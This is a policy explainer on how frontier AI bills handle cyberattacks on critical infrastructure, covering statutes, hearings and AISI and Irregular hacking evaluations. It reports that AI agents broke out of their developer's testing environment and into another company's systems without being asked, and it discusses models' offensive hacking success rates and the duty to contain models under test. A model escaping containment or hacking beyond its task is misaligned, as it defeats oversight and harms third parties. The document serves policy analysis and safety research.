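# Writing a frontier AI law on cyberattacks and critical infrastructure: what it must assume about attackers

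## What a frontier AI bill does and what it assumes about attackers

A frontier AI law places duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, to prevent a short list of very severe harms. California and New York have enacted such laws, and the European Union has a broader one. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill still in committee, would add a federal law. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks as they stood in June 2026. Every US bill among them covers cyberattacks, as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious crimes that a model commits with minimal human control.

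The duties are mostly about documents and procedures. CSIS found four in all nine texts: the developer must write a safety framework (a plan for finding and handling severe risks), publish it, assess its models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures to reduce the risks it finds. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the FRONTIER Act would add yearly outside audits, licensed verifiers for the very largest developers, and incident reports to a new official in the Commerce Department. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.

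Hacking is already a crime. The bill's duties apply earlier, to the AI model an attacker might use, and they work only if the drafters roughly understood how attacks with such a model happen.

### Models, attacks and infrastructure

The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training uses these operations to repeatedly adjust the numerical parameters (the "weights") that turn a model's input into its output.

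The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate proposal in the Emerging Technology Observatory's collection, writes the threshold out in full as 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 operations. A machine that performed a thousand trillion operations every second would need about 3,200 years to reach it, and ten thousand such machines would need about 116 days. The threshold is a running total, not a speed, although CSIS describes the unit as operations per second. It is only a stand-in for ability, since a developer can count operations without testing whether the model can hack anything.

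A cyberattack, in the ordinary sense, is the deliberate use of computers to break into, steal from, disrupt or damage other computers or the things they control. That includes stealing a customer list as well as shutting down a power station. The definitions section of the FRONTIER Act uses the terms "cyberattack" and "cyber weapon" without defining them, so a court would have to decide how much they cover unless another provision or a regulation defined them.

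Critical infrastructure, by contrast, has had a federal definition since 2001, when Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act weeks after the September 11 attacks. *Critical infrastructures protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), applies the term to "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety. Because the definition depends on the consequences of losing an asset, it can be read broadly. After the Department of Homeland Security asked states to nominate assets, its database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 and included petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). A later, stricter list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, of which 88 were in the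 most critical tier.

A drafter who wants to use this definition has to incorporate it by reference, as many statutes do, because subsection (e) applies only to its own section of the Code. The FRONTIER Act does not define critical infrastructure. Its definitions measure harm by people killed or seriously injured and by property damaged or lost, so an attack on a water system counts the same as an attack on any other target that causes the same injuries and damage.

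For power and water, the distinction between office computers and operational technology also matters. NIST's *operational technology* (2016), an entry in the US standards institute's glossary, defines the term as programmable systems that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do, such as industrial control and transportation systems. NIST notes that such systems exist in all critical infrastructures. An intruder who encrypts the billing records on a water company's office computers doesn't stop the water, but one who reaches the pump controllers can.

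### Three kinds of law

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to break into a water utility and shut off its pumps. Three bodies of law apply, each to a different party.

Computer-crime law punishes the criminal. The main federal statute in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it an offence to access a computer without authorization. To enforce it, prosecutors need a defendant they can identify and reach, and many attackers live abroad.

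Infrastructure rules fall on the utility, but much of the American system relies on cooperation rather than binding rules, because private companies own a large part of the infrastructure. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates voluntary partnerships across 16 sectors, and owners may have to pay considerable sums up front for better security. The arrangement is also changing. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended several of the bodies through which government and industry had coordinated since 2006, and told federal agencies to hand most of the work of managing infrastructure risk to the states.

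A frontier AI bill regulates the model's developer rather than the attacker or the victim. CSIS found that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put obligations on developers alone, whereas California's failed SB 1047 also covered companies that rent out computing power and even auditors. Regulating developers is attractive because rules for a few companies can affect a great many attackers and utilities. But a developer often cannot tell what a user intends, since the same request can help an attacker find a weakness in a system or help the system's owner fix it.

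Suppose instead that no criminal is involved, and the model breaks into the utility during a test without anyone asking it to. Computer-crime law is hard to apply here, because crimes generally require a person with a guilty state of mind. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem for theft, extortion and violent crimes by applying a different standard, which is whether the model's conduct would be a crime if an individual had committed it. The utility's own duties don't change. The developer is the obvious party left to hold responsible for the model, and this is the kind of event where a frontier AI bill overlaps least with older law.

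The federal bill would leave the other two bodies of law largely alone. According to Trahan's office, its section on state law preserves generally applicable statutes and state rules on those who deploy and use AI. Other proposals separate these areas of law less clearly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create grounds to sue both the operators and the developers of AI agents over hacking incidents. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer rather than only answering questions.

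### Five assumptions

Anyone drafting a frontier AI bill has to take a position on five factual questions about attacks. Some drafters state their positions openly in a list of findings, but drafters more often build them into definitions, where a reader can miss them.

1. Who attacks. The candidates run from a teenager with no training through criminal gangs to a state's intelligence service, and they include the model itself. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk names no attacker. But safeguards are not neutral in the same way: a model that refuses suspicious requests may defeat the teenager, and does nothing against a state that has stolen the weights and removed the refusals.

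2. How much the model adds. The term for this is uplift, the difference between what an attacker can do with the model and what the same attacker could do without it. The FRONTIER Act leaves out risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere, and harms to which the model did not materially contribute. Both exclusions suppose that someone can measure the difference.

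3. Whether a human directs the attack. A person may choose the target and let the model do most of the work, or the model may act with no meaningful human oversight. The two cases can look identical from inside the victim's network.

4. How much damage one incident does. US texts set a high bar in casualties or dollars, and most require a single incident to reach it. Ten thousand small thefts from ten thousand companies may then fall outside, whatever they add up to. Drafters have wavered on this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, had no single-incident requirement. The bill its sponsors introduced in July has one.

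5. How soon the capability is widely available. If only a handful of companies can build a model that hacks well, duties on those companies may hold the danger back. Once a model that anyone can download does the same, they cannot. The FRONTIER Act gives large developers at least a year from enactment to publish their frameworks, and it lets the regulator raise the coverage thresholds but contains no matching power to lower them. That suits a world in which the dangerous models remain the ones with the largest training runs. It suits less well a world in which smaller models catch up.

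The third assumption shows most simply how much depends on each one. In the water utility example, the model, the damage and the date can stay the same while the useful clause changes. If a person directed the attack, the useful clause is one that makes the developer limit the help its model gives to users, through tests of what the model will assist with, refusals, and checks on suspicious accounts. If the model attacked on its own while the developer was testing it, there was no user to refuse and no account to close, so the useful clause is one on containment, which covers how the developer isolates and watches a model before release. A bill with only one of these clauses would not address the other event. California's SB 53, in the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, mentions cyberattacks under conduct without meaningful human oversight, but its clause on expert assistance lists only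 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The federal bill's clause on assistance adds cyber weapons.

In the summer of 2026, the week the FRONTIER Act was introduced, co-sponsor Erin Houchin said that an advanced system "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" and reached systems it was never supposed to touch, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill already required developers to report incidents involving loss of control. A month later, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking new language on model containment because of the incident, in which agents from the AI company OpenAI had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such language would add a duty to prevent escapes to the existing duty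 to report them.

### The texts and their status in early December 2026

The dates below for the state and European texts come mainly from CSIS, and the federal bill's introduction date comes from the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

- June 2024, EU AI Act: enacted. Its original timetable starts the duties on general-purpose models in August 2025 and the fines for breaking them in August 2026.
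- September 2024, California SB 1047: dead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.
- September 2025, California SB 53: law, in effect since January 2026.
- December 2025, New York RAISE Act: signed, since amended, and due to take effect on January 1, 2027.
- Mid-2026, Illinois SB 315: passed by the legislature, with the governor's signature less well documented (see below).
- July 23, 2026, FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): introduced in the House and referred to two committees. It is not law.
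- November 19, 2026, reworked FRONTIER Act: an outline from Trahan, without full text.

The New York start date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Earlier versions of the act still circulate, so any quotation should be checked against the amended text. The evidence that Illinois has enacted SB 315 is weaker. The Future of Privacy Forum listed the bill as awaiting signature when it compared it with the federal discussion draft, and by late July Trahan's office was counting it among existing state "statutes". That suggests the governor had signed it, but a sponsor's summary is less reliable than the state's own record.

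Newsom vetoed the most demanding bill, and the bills that became law stay close to what the large developers already did voluntarily, a pattern CSIS sees across the states. Europe is the exception. Its regime covers more models than any US state law and counts the disruption of infrastructure as a harm in its own right.

Whether the state laws survive depends on preemption, the rule by which a federal statute displaces state ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and its sponsors named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. Trahan's November outline would instead make the federal rules a floor and leave more protective state laws in force, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. A companion piece,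 *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), raises the question of who decides which state laws are "more protective".

The rewrite may also end the bill's bipartisan authorship. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. According to the same report, the new version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors.

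The July text has little time left to pass. Bills that have not passed lapse when the 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will need to reintroduce it under a new number. The same deadline applies to a rival bill, the American AI Security Act of November 10, which would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release for a 30-day review, extendable by another 30 days. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* contrasts that bill with President Trump's executive order of June 2, which offers developers only a voluntary review.

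Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but four votes short of the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, as Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and he expects those numbers to be hard to reach without weakening the rules. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53 as a California state senator, will be among the new House members. New York's law takes effect two days before the new members' terms begin.

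## Making the case that a law is needed

Sponsors explain their bills in several places. Some bills, including SB 53, have a findings clause, in which the legislature declares the facts it is acting on. In California, committee staff also write an analysis of each bill before a hearing, which includes the sponsor's statement and the letters for and against. The reasons for a federal law appear mostly in hearings and press releases.

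The argument in these documents has four premises: frontier models can now help people carry out serious cyberattacks, or carry them out alone; the losses fall on people who have no contract with the developer; only the developer can see what a model can do before its release; and developers' voluntary promises are not enough. Separating them helps because each supports a different kind of duty, and a bill can easily rest on a premise that doesn't support the duty it imposes.

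### Can models do serious damage?

In June 2024, the critical harms that California's SB 1047 aimed to prevent were still a forecast. They included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In *SB 1047* (2024), a pre-hearing analysis, staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, could cause a critical harm. They said models at the bill's threshold, trained with about ten times as much computing, might also prove harmless.

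By September 2025, the same committee's *SB 53* (2025) treated the threat as current. Staff wrote that some frontier models had become more proficient at cyberattacks and that AI could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, which lowered the technical barriers for attackers. Members of Congress have since watched a model do this. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, described a demonstration in which staff of the AI company Anthropic told its Mythos model to find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts, and it did, according to a release from his committee. The demonstration is weak evidence about real banks, since Anthropic decided what the members saw, but it evidently persuaded Garbarino that Congress should act soon.

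A critic who accepts all this can still call catastrophe speculative, because breaking into one network is a long way from killing fifty people. An earlier *SB 53* analysis (July 2025) reported critics' view that the evidence was too limited to justify regulation and that premature safeguards could stifle innovation. The committee's staff replied with the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, a survey by nearly 100 experts. Rules based on thin evidence may be useless or unnecessary, but if capabilities jump suddenly, a legislature that waited for better evidence may be too late. In 2024 they had quoted the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which predicted more bluntly that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm.

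The dilemma is real, but it doesn't favor either side by itself, and an argument for early action that rests on it would apply to almost any imagined danger. It best supports duties that cost little and that a legislature can easily reverse, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident. SB 53 consists largely of such duties. SB 1047 would have gone further and prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and such a ban needs stronger evidence than these duties do.

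### Who bears the losses?

A developer's contract with its customers can set a price, ban misuse and limit the developer's liability. A household that loses its water because someone used the developer's model to attack the utility is not a party to that contract. Economists call such a loss an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the party whose choices produced it. Because the developer pays for safeguards while strangers get much of the benefit, it has reason to buy fewer of them than the public would want.

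If the risk is to utilities and hospitals, though, Congress could protect them directly. In May 2026 Don Bacon, a Republican, and James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, argued for rebuilding CISA, which then had about 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats*. Congress could also place duties on the operators. At a House hearing on July 22, members of both parties asked whether operators need stronger monitoring and patching requirements, according to *AI, Cybersecurity, And The Expanding Threat Landscape*, by the law firm Wiley.

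Several bills take the defensive approach. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four introduced in November to strengthen federal cyber defense. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, but without power to regulate or enforce. The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October by one member from each party, would have NIST develop voluntary standards for defending infrastructure with AI, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

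The large advantage of spending on defense over regulating developers is that it works whatever model the attacker uses, including a foreign or downloaded one. But Garbarino pointed out that older water and power systems weren't designed to be digital, and that some of their vulnerabilities may be impossible to fix. The case for spending on defense is strong as advice on where public money should go next, but much weaker as a reason to leave developers unregulated, because a duty to test and report costs the Treasury little and takes nothing from the utilities.

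### Does existing law already cover it?

The two parties argued over this on December 2 at *Defend, Detect, Disclose* (2026), a hearing of two House Oversight Committee subcommittees. Two of the participants had shown their leanings at a roundtable in April, before the summer's incidents. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared AI in factories to Star Trek, and that Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place.

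In December, Frost argued that companies able to build models capable of such breaches must also secure the systems they run, and cannot use the excuse that the models are too powerful to control. Morgan Plummer, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked Congress to require testing for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, reporting of serious incidents, and access for independent evaluators. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) also describes the outline of a new bill, the SAFE AI Act, which would require developers to publish and enforce safety frameworks and disclose autonomous research, with civil penalties for violations.

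Before Congress writes more laws, Burlison wanted to know where existing ones, such as those against fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers, fall short. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, agreed that the government should first use the powers it has. He pointed to the commission's power to investigate companies' data security. He also disputed the idea that models "go rogue". He said that people designed the test environments, issued the credentials and started the runs, and that the law can require them to take reasonable care.

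As Johnson explains, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes a party criminally liable only if it specifically intended to access a computer without authorization, and in many of the reported incidents nobody asked the model to hack anything. Stricter enforcement would not close that gap, which answers Burlison's question for these cases. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for what their agents do.

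When a criminal directs the model, the existing offense already applies, and the case for a law on developers is about prevention.

Civil liability is a better objection, because Chilson's point about human decisions is sound and a negligence claim doesn't need criminal intent. But the victim has to sue after the damage and prove carelessness from records that the developer holds. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson himself said regulators could establish a clear duty to mitigate grave risks if current law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms". That condition is the externality argument, and sponsors should try to show that it holds.

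Burlison also worried that a regulation may take two or three years to develop, and that the technology will have changed by then. Another witness, Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, gave an example of such a delay. He complained that the government still lacks a full picture of attacks on private companies because it has not implemented the incident-reporting law for critical infrastructure that Congress passed in 2022. Such delays do the most harm to detailed technical rules, and less to a statute that makes each developer write, follow and update its own plan.

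The parties are less clearly divided than the hearing suggested. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, is sponsoring the SAFE AI Act with two Democrats, and Garbarino favors testing and guardrails as long as they don't slow development.

### Who can see the danger first?

The externality argument supports making developers pay for harm, but California's SB 53 does little of that. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's training cost for a first offense. That maximum would have been at least $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company above the law's $500 million revenue line. SB 53 mainly requires developers to provide information, so its justification depends on the claim that they know things nobody else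 does.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025 by a working group of academics whom Newsom appointed, states that frontier developers have the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks. It draws a parallel with tobacco companies that hid what they knew about lung cancer. The Assembly committee quotes both passages, and its staff reasoned that reports on released models alone would come too late because developers use models internally before releasing them. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

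The claim is strongest for unreleased models, because once a model is public, outside researchers can also test it. The claim also doesn't settle which developers the state should question, the weak point Newsom attacked in his September 2024 veto message on SB 1047.

SB 1047 covered models based on the size and cost of their training. Newsom objected that smaller, specialized models might become "equally or even more dangerous", and that a law aimed at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was deployed in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A year later, three business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce made a related objection to SB 53, citing DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as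 proof that a small company can build a powerful model. The working group had also cautioned against using a company's size as the test.

Newsom was right that size is an imperfect guide, but his alternative, judging a model by where it is deployed, suits other harms better than hacking. Whether a model runs in a hospital matters when it helps decide treatment. Someone attacking a water utility can use an ordinary coding assistant from home, and the only high-risk environment involved is the target's. A law based on deployment would miss this attacker. A threshold based on computing power at least covers the coding assistant if the model behind it is large enough, and the developer can know before training starts whether the law applies.

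Newsom later signed SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added the revenue threshold for its heavier duties. He evidently found a size test acceptable once it triggered lighter duties. The law also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

### Why aren't promises enough?

The 2024 analysis opens with a letter from current and former employees of OpenAI, who wrote that AI companies "have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Later in the document, staff defended SB 1047 as light regulation because its risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Opponents can use the same point to ask what a law adds if companies already comply.

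In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic wrote that without a law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety and disclosure programs in order to compete. Anthropic had an interest in a rule that it said it already met, but its reasoning is sound, because a company can keep a safety promise more easily when every rival must keep it too.

SB 53 makes the promise partly binding by penalizing a large developer that breaks its own published framework. But the developer writes the framework, and the law sets no standard for how demanding it must be, so a developer can comply with a weak one. Before the bill passed, its sponsors also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

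A law that goes beyond promises raises the worry that restrictions on models will deprive defenders of them. The ability to find flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and Garbarino said that in the Mythos demonstration the model also fixed the vulnerability it had found. Walkinshaw hopes the government and the economy can deploy the most advanced models faster than attackers do. Sam Rubin, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, testified at the December hearing that defenders now face too much data, moving too fast, for people to handle alone.

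This objection has force against any rule that delays or blocks a release, including SB 1047's prohibition, the FRONTIER Act's power to suspend a model, and the 30-day review in the American AI Security Act. It doesn't apply to SB 53, which lets a developer release any model as long as it publishes the required reports. A drafter who wants a review period can answer much of the objection by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review.

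The present voluntary arrangement also does not give all defenders equal access to advanced models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, said in June that the developer of the most advanced model had judged it too dangerous for public release and shared it with roughly fifty large companies. Small utilities and local governments, which Walkinshaw called "soft targets", are the defenders least likely to get such access.

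### How much evidence is enough?

Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that the state had no role, though opponents of regulation sometimes cite his veto as if he had seen no problem. He asked for a law based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence of what they can do and how quickly that is changing.

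The working group told legislators to look at marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. For cyberattacks, this is how much the model helps attackers beyond what existing tools already do, and only that additional help counts in favor of a law. The group recommended that the law require developers to report incidents and that users report them voluntarily, so that evidence would accumulate, since it did not expect legislators to have all of it in advance.

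The committee itself applied the test only superficially. Its staff wrote that a large-scale cyberattack once took a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and find the weaknesses itself. That plausibly explains why the difference might be large, but doesn't show how large it is.

After the summer of 2026, sponsors such as Houchin could point to real escapes from testing. These events easily meet the working group's test for autonomous attacks, because search engines don't break into companies on their own and the baseline is therefore close to zero. They are much weaker evidence of how far a model helps a criminal, or of whether an attack could reach the scale the statutes require. Chilson and METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, have also attributed the hacks partly to companies deliberately lowering their guardrails for the tests.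 The incidents are good evidence for a duty to contain models during testing, but a sponsor who wants to limit what users can ask for needs other evidence.

An event like a model escaping a test and breaking into another company did more to move Congress than any forecast had, but SB 53 might not have required the developer to report it. The bill's July 2025 text required developers to report a loss of control that caused death, injury or damage to property. The September text covers only death and bodily injury, so a break-in that hurt nobody would probably not count as a loss-of-control incident.

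Sponsors should also be careful about which events they cite. MeriTalk's *As AI Cyber Threat Increases, Congress May Act* reports that Moira Bergin, a senior Democratic aide on the House Homeland Security Committee, linked the pressure on members to a run of recent outages, including a nationwide halt to flights. The same day, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told the Senate that the halt was caused by a badly configured router. Bergin was describing the public mood and said members wanted a fix "whatever the cause". That is a fair reason to spend money on networks, but it would be a poor reason to regulate AI developers.

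### When the reasons and the clause don't match

When the case for a law is weak, the bill's stated reason often describes one threat while its operative clause covers another. SB 53 developed this mismatch as it went through the legislature. In July 2025, its list of dangerous capabilities included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". By September, after amendments to address opponents' concerns, the bill covered a cyberattack only if the model carried it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision.

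The staff give their reasons in nearly the same words in the July and September analyses. They warn that malicious actors, including state-sponsored ones, could use AI to launch large-scale attacks on people, organizations and infrastructure such as power grids. Both warnings are about people using a model for their own ends.

Ogles asked his subcommittee to imagine a Chinese state hacker who is already inside American power and water systems and has a model that finds unknown flaws faster than any human team. Suppose this hacker chooses a power grid, supervises the model and causes $2 billion in damage. The clause on cyberattacks doesn't apply, because a human supervised the attack. The clause on evading control doesn't apply either, because the model did what its user wanted, and the clause on expert assistance doesn't mention cyberattacks. The attack that best fits the committee's reasons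 therefore falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, and a developer could legally leave it out of its framework.

A sponsor could just as easily make the opposite mistake, opening a bill with the escapes of summer 2026 and then writing clauses only about refusing dangerous requests, although nobody had requested those attacks. Drafters can catch both errors by writing down, for each finding, who attacks, what they attack and whether a person is in charge, and then pointing to the clause that covers that case. If no clause does, they need to change either the finding or the bill's clauses. They should repeat the exercise after every round of amendments.

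## Reading the tests of AI hacking ability

To apply the marginal-risk test that California's working group recommended, a legislature needs measurements of what models can do. Many public measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that often gets access to leading models before release. Private security firms publish others.

A test result is a success rate under particular conditions. Four conditions matter most: whether the developer's safeguards were on, whether anyone defended the target, how much computing power the tester allowed, and how often the model succeeded over repeated runs. News coverage tends to leave these out. In December, Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* both gave the time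 of the model's fastest run in their headlines. The median run took about 15 hours, a figure Engadget's article gives further down.

### Single challenges

The simplest test gives a model one target that contains a weakness and a hidden string of text, called a flag. The model is supposed to reach the flag by exploiting the weakness. AISI had 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The easiest tasks suit what AISI calls a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst who knows little about security, while the hardest usually need a specialist.

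No model could complete a specialist-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed them 73 percent of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI gave each model about five runs per task, each with a computing budget of up to 50 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in AISI's next comparison GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent and Mythos Preview 68.6 percent, a gap within the margin of error. A bill's sponsor could fairly say that two companies had reached about the same level, but not that one was ahead.

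Single challenges are easy to repeat, so they are good for comparing models over time. They are poor evidence that a model can carry out a whole attack, because the tester guarantees a weakness to find and removes most of the obstacles a real attacker would face. AISI notes that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines.

The tasks also stop being informative once models pass nearly all of them. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 single tasks at least once and averaged 100 percent in two of the three categories. In the third, evasion, it averaged 52 percent, compared with 51 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that result holds more widely, models are getting much better at breaking in without getting better at staying hidden, which would leave defenders a chance to catch them.

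### Flaws in real software

In a harder test, the model attacks software that people actually use, with no planted weakness. It may exploit a known flaw, which usually has a fix that some owners haven't installed, or find an unknown one, called a zero-day, which has no fix. If models are mainly good at exploiting known flaws, rules that make utilities install fixes faster would remove much of the risk. Such rules don't help against zero-days, so skill at finding them strengthens the case for putting duties on the AI developer.

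Irregular's FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on current software and hardware. Some require finding a new flaw, and others use a known one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 63 percent of the easy ones, 30 percent of the medium and 39 percent of the hard. Neither model solved any in the top "elite" tier. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so people's predictions are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. A statute that referred to "expert-level" tasks would have the same problem.

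Astra also found several zero-days, which Irregular is reporting to the software's makers. One is in a widely used database system. Another is in a common browser, but it would not by itself compromise an ordinary user's browser, because Irregular had switched off one of the browser's protections for the test.

The overall score does not separate known flaws from unknown ones. Irregular's post also omits the computing budget and the status of the safeguards. The firm, which worked with OpenAI on the tests, concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets.

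### Simulated networks

A cyber range tests something closer to a whole attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network but no login credentials.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos was still improving when it reached that limit.

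The step counts show where a model gets stuck, which a final success rate doesn't. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, argues that a good evaluation should show which parts of the work an agent can and cannot do. A model that stops at step 22 has failed the test, but it could still save a skilled attacker most of a day's work.

The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI's post doesn't say whether the safeguards were on. AISI concluded from these results that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* turned this into a stronger claim, that Mythos "can't reliably execute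 autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested Mythos on hardened networks, so a legislator who relied on the article would have wrongly believed that it had been tested on them and had fallen short.

In May AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, which simulates an industrial target, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, a figure AISI had first reported as 2 of 10.

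The rise from 3 to 6 may be partly luck, because there were so few attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, with a true success rate of around 45 percent, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap at least that wide in either direction. The success on the industrial range is further evidence that the model had improved. Its name had not changed, so a law that requires one test per named model could miss a real jump in ability.

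### What three successes in ten attempts mean

Suppose a model's true chance of taking over a network is 30 percent per try. An attacker who is shut out after the first failure succeeds 30 percent of the time. If the attacker can instead fail unnoticed and start again, the chance of five failures in a row is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent, so the chance of at least one success in five tries is about 83 percent. With ten tries, it rises to about 97 percent.

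Many real cases lie in between. If each failure has a 50 percent chance of alerting the victim, who then locks the attacker out, the chance of success within five tries is 46 percent. If the victim notices only one failure in ten, the chance rises to 73 percent. The same test score can therefore mean a modest or a serious threat, depending on how well the target watches its network.

This arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent. That is reasonable for The Last Ones, since AISI ran all ten attempts on the same network and the model sometimes got through. It may not hold elsewhere, because if a network has an obstacle that the model cannot get past, more tries will not help.

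Ten attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With three successes in ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Five unnoticed tries would have a 29 percent chance of at least one success at the low end of that range, and more than 99 percent at the high end. Irregular's multi-stage scenarios show a similar difference between one try and several. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59 percent, but it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios.

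It also matters whether the attacker needs a particular victim. A criminal gang that will rob any company can accept being detected and move on to the next one. With a 30 percent success rate, it would expect to break into three of ten similar networks, even if every failure raised an alarm. Someone who wants to shut down one city's water supply may get only one chance.

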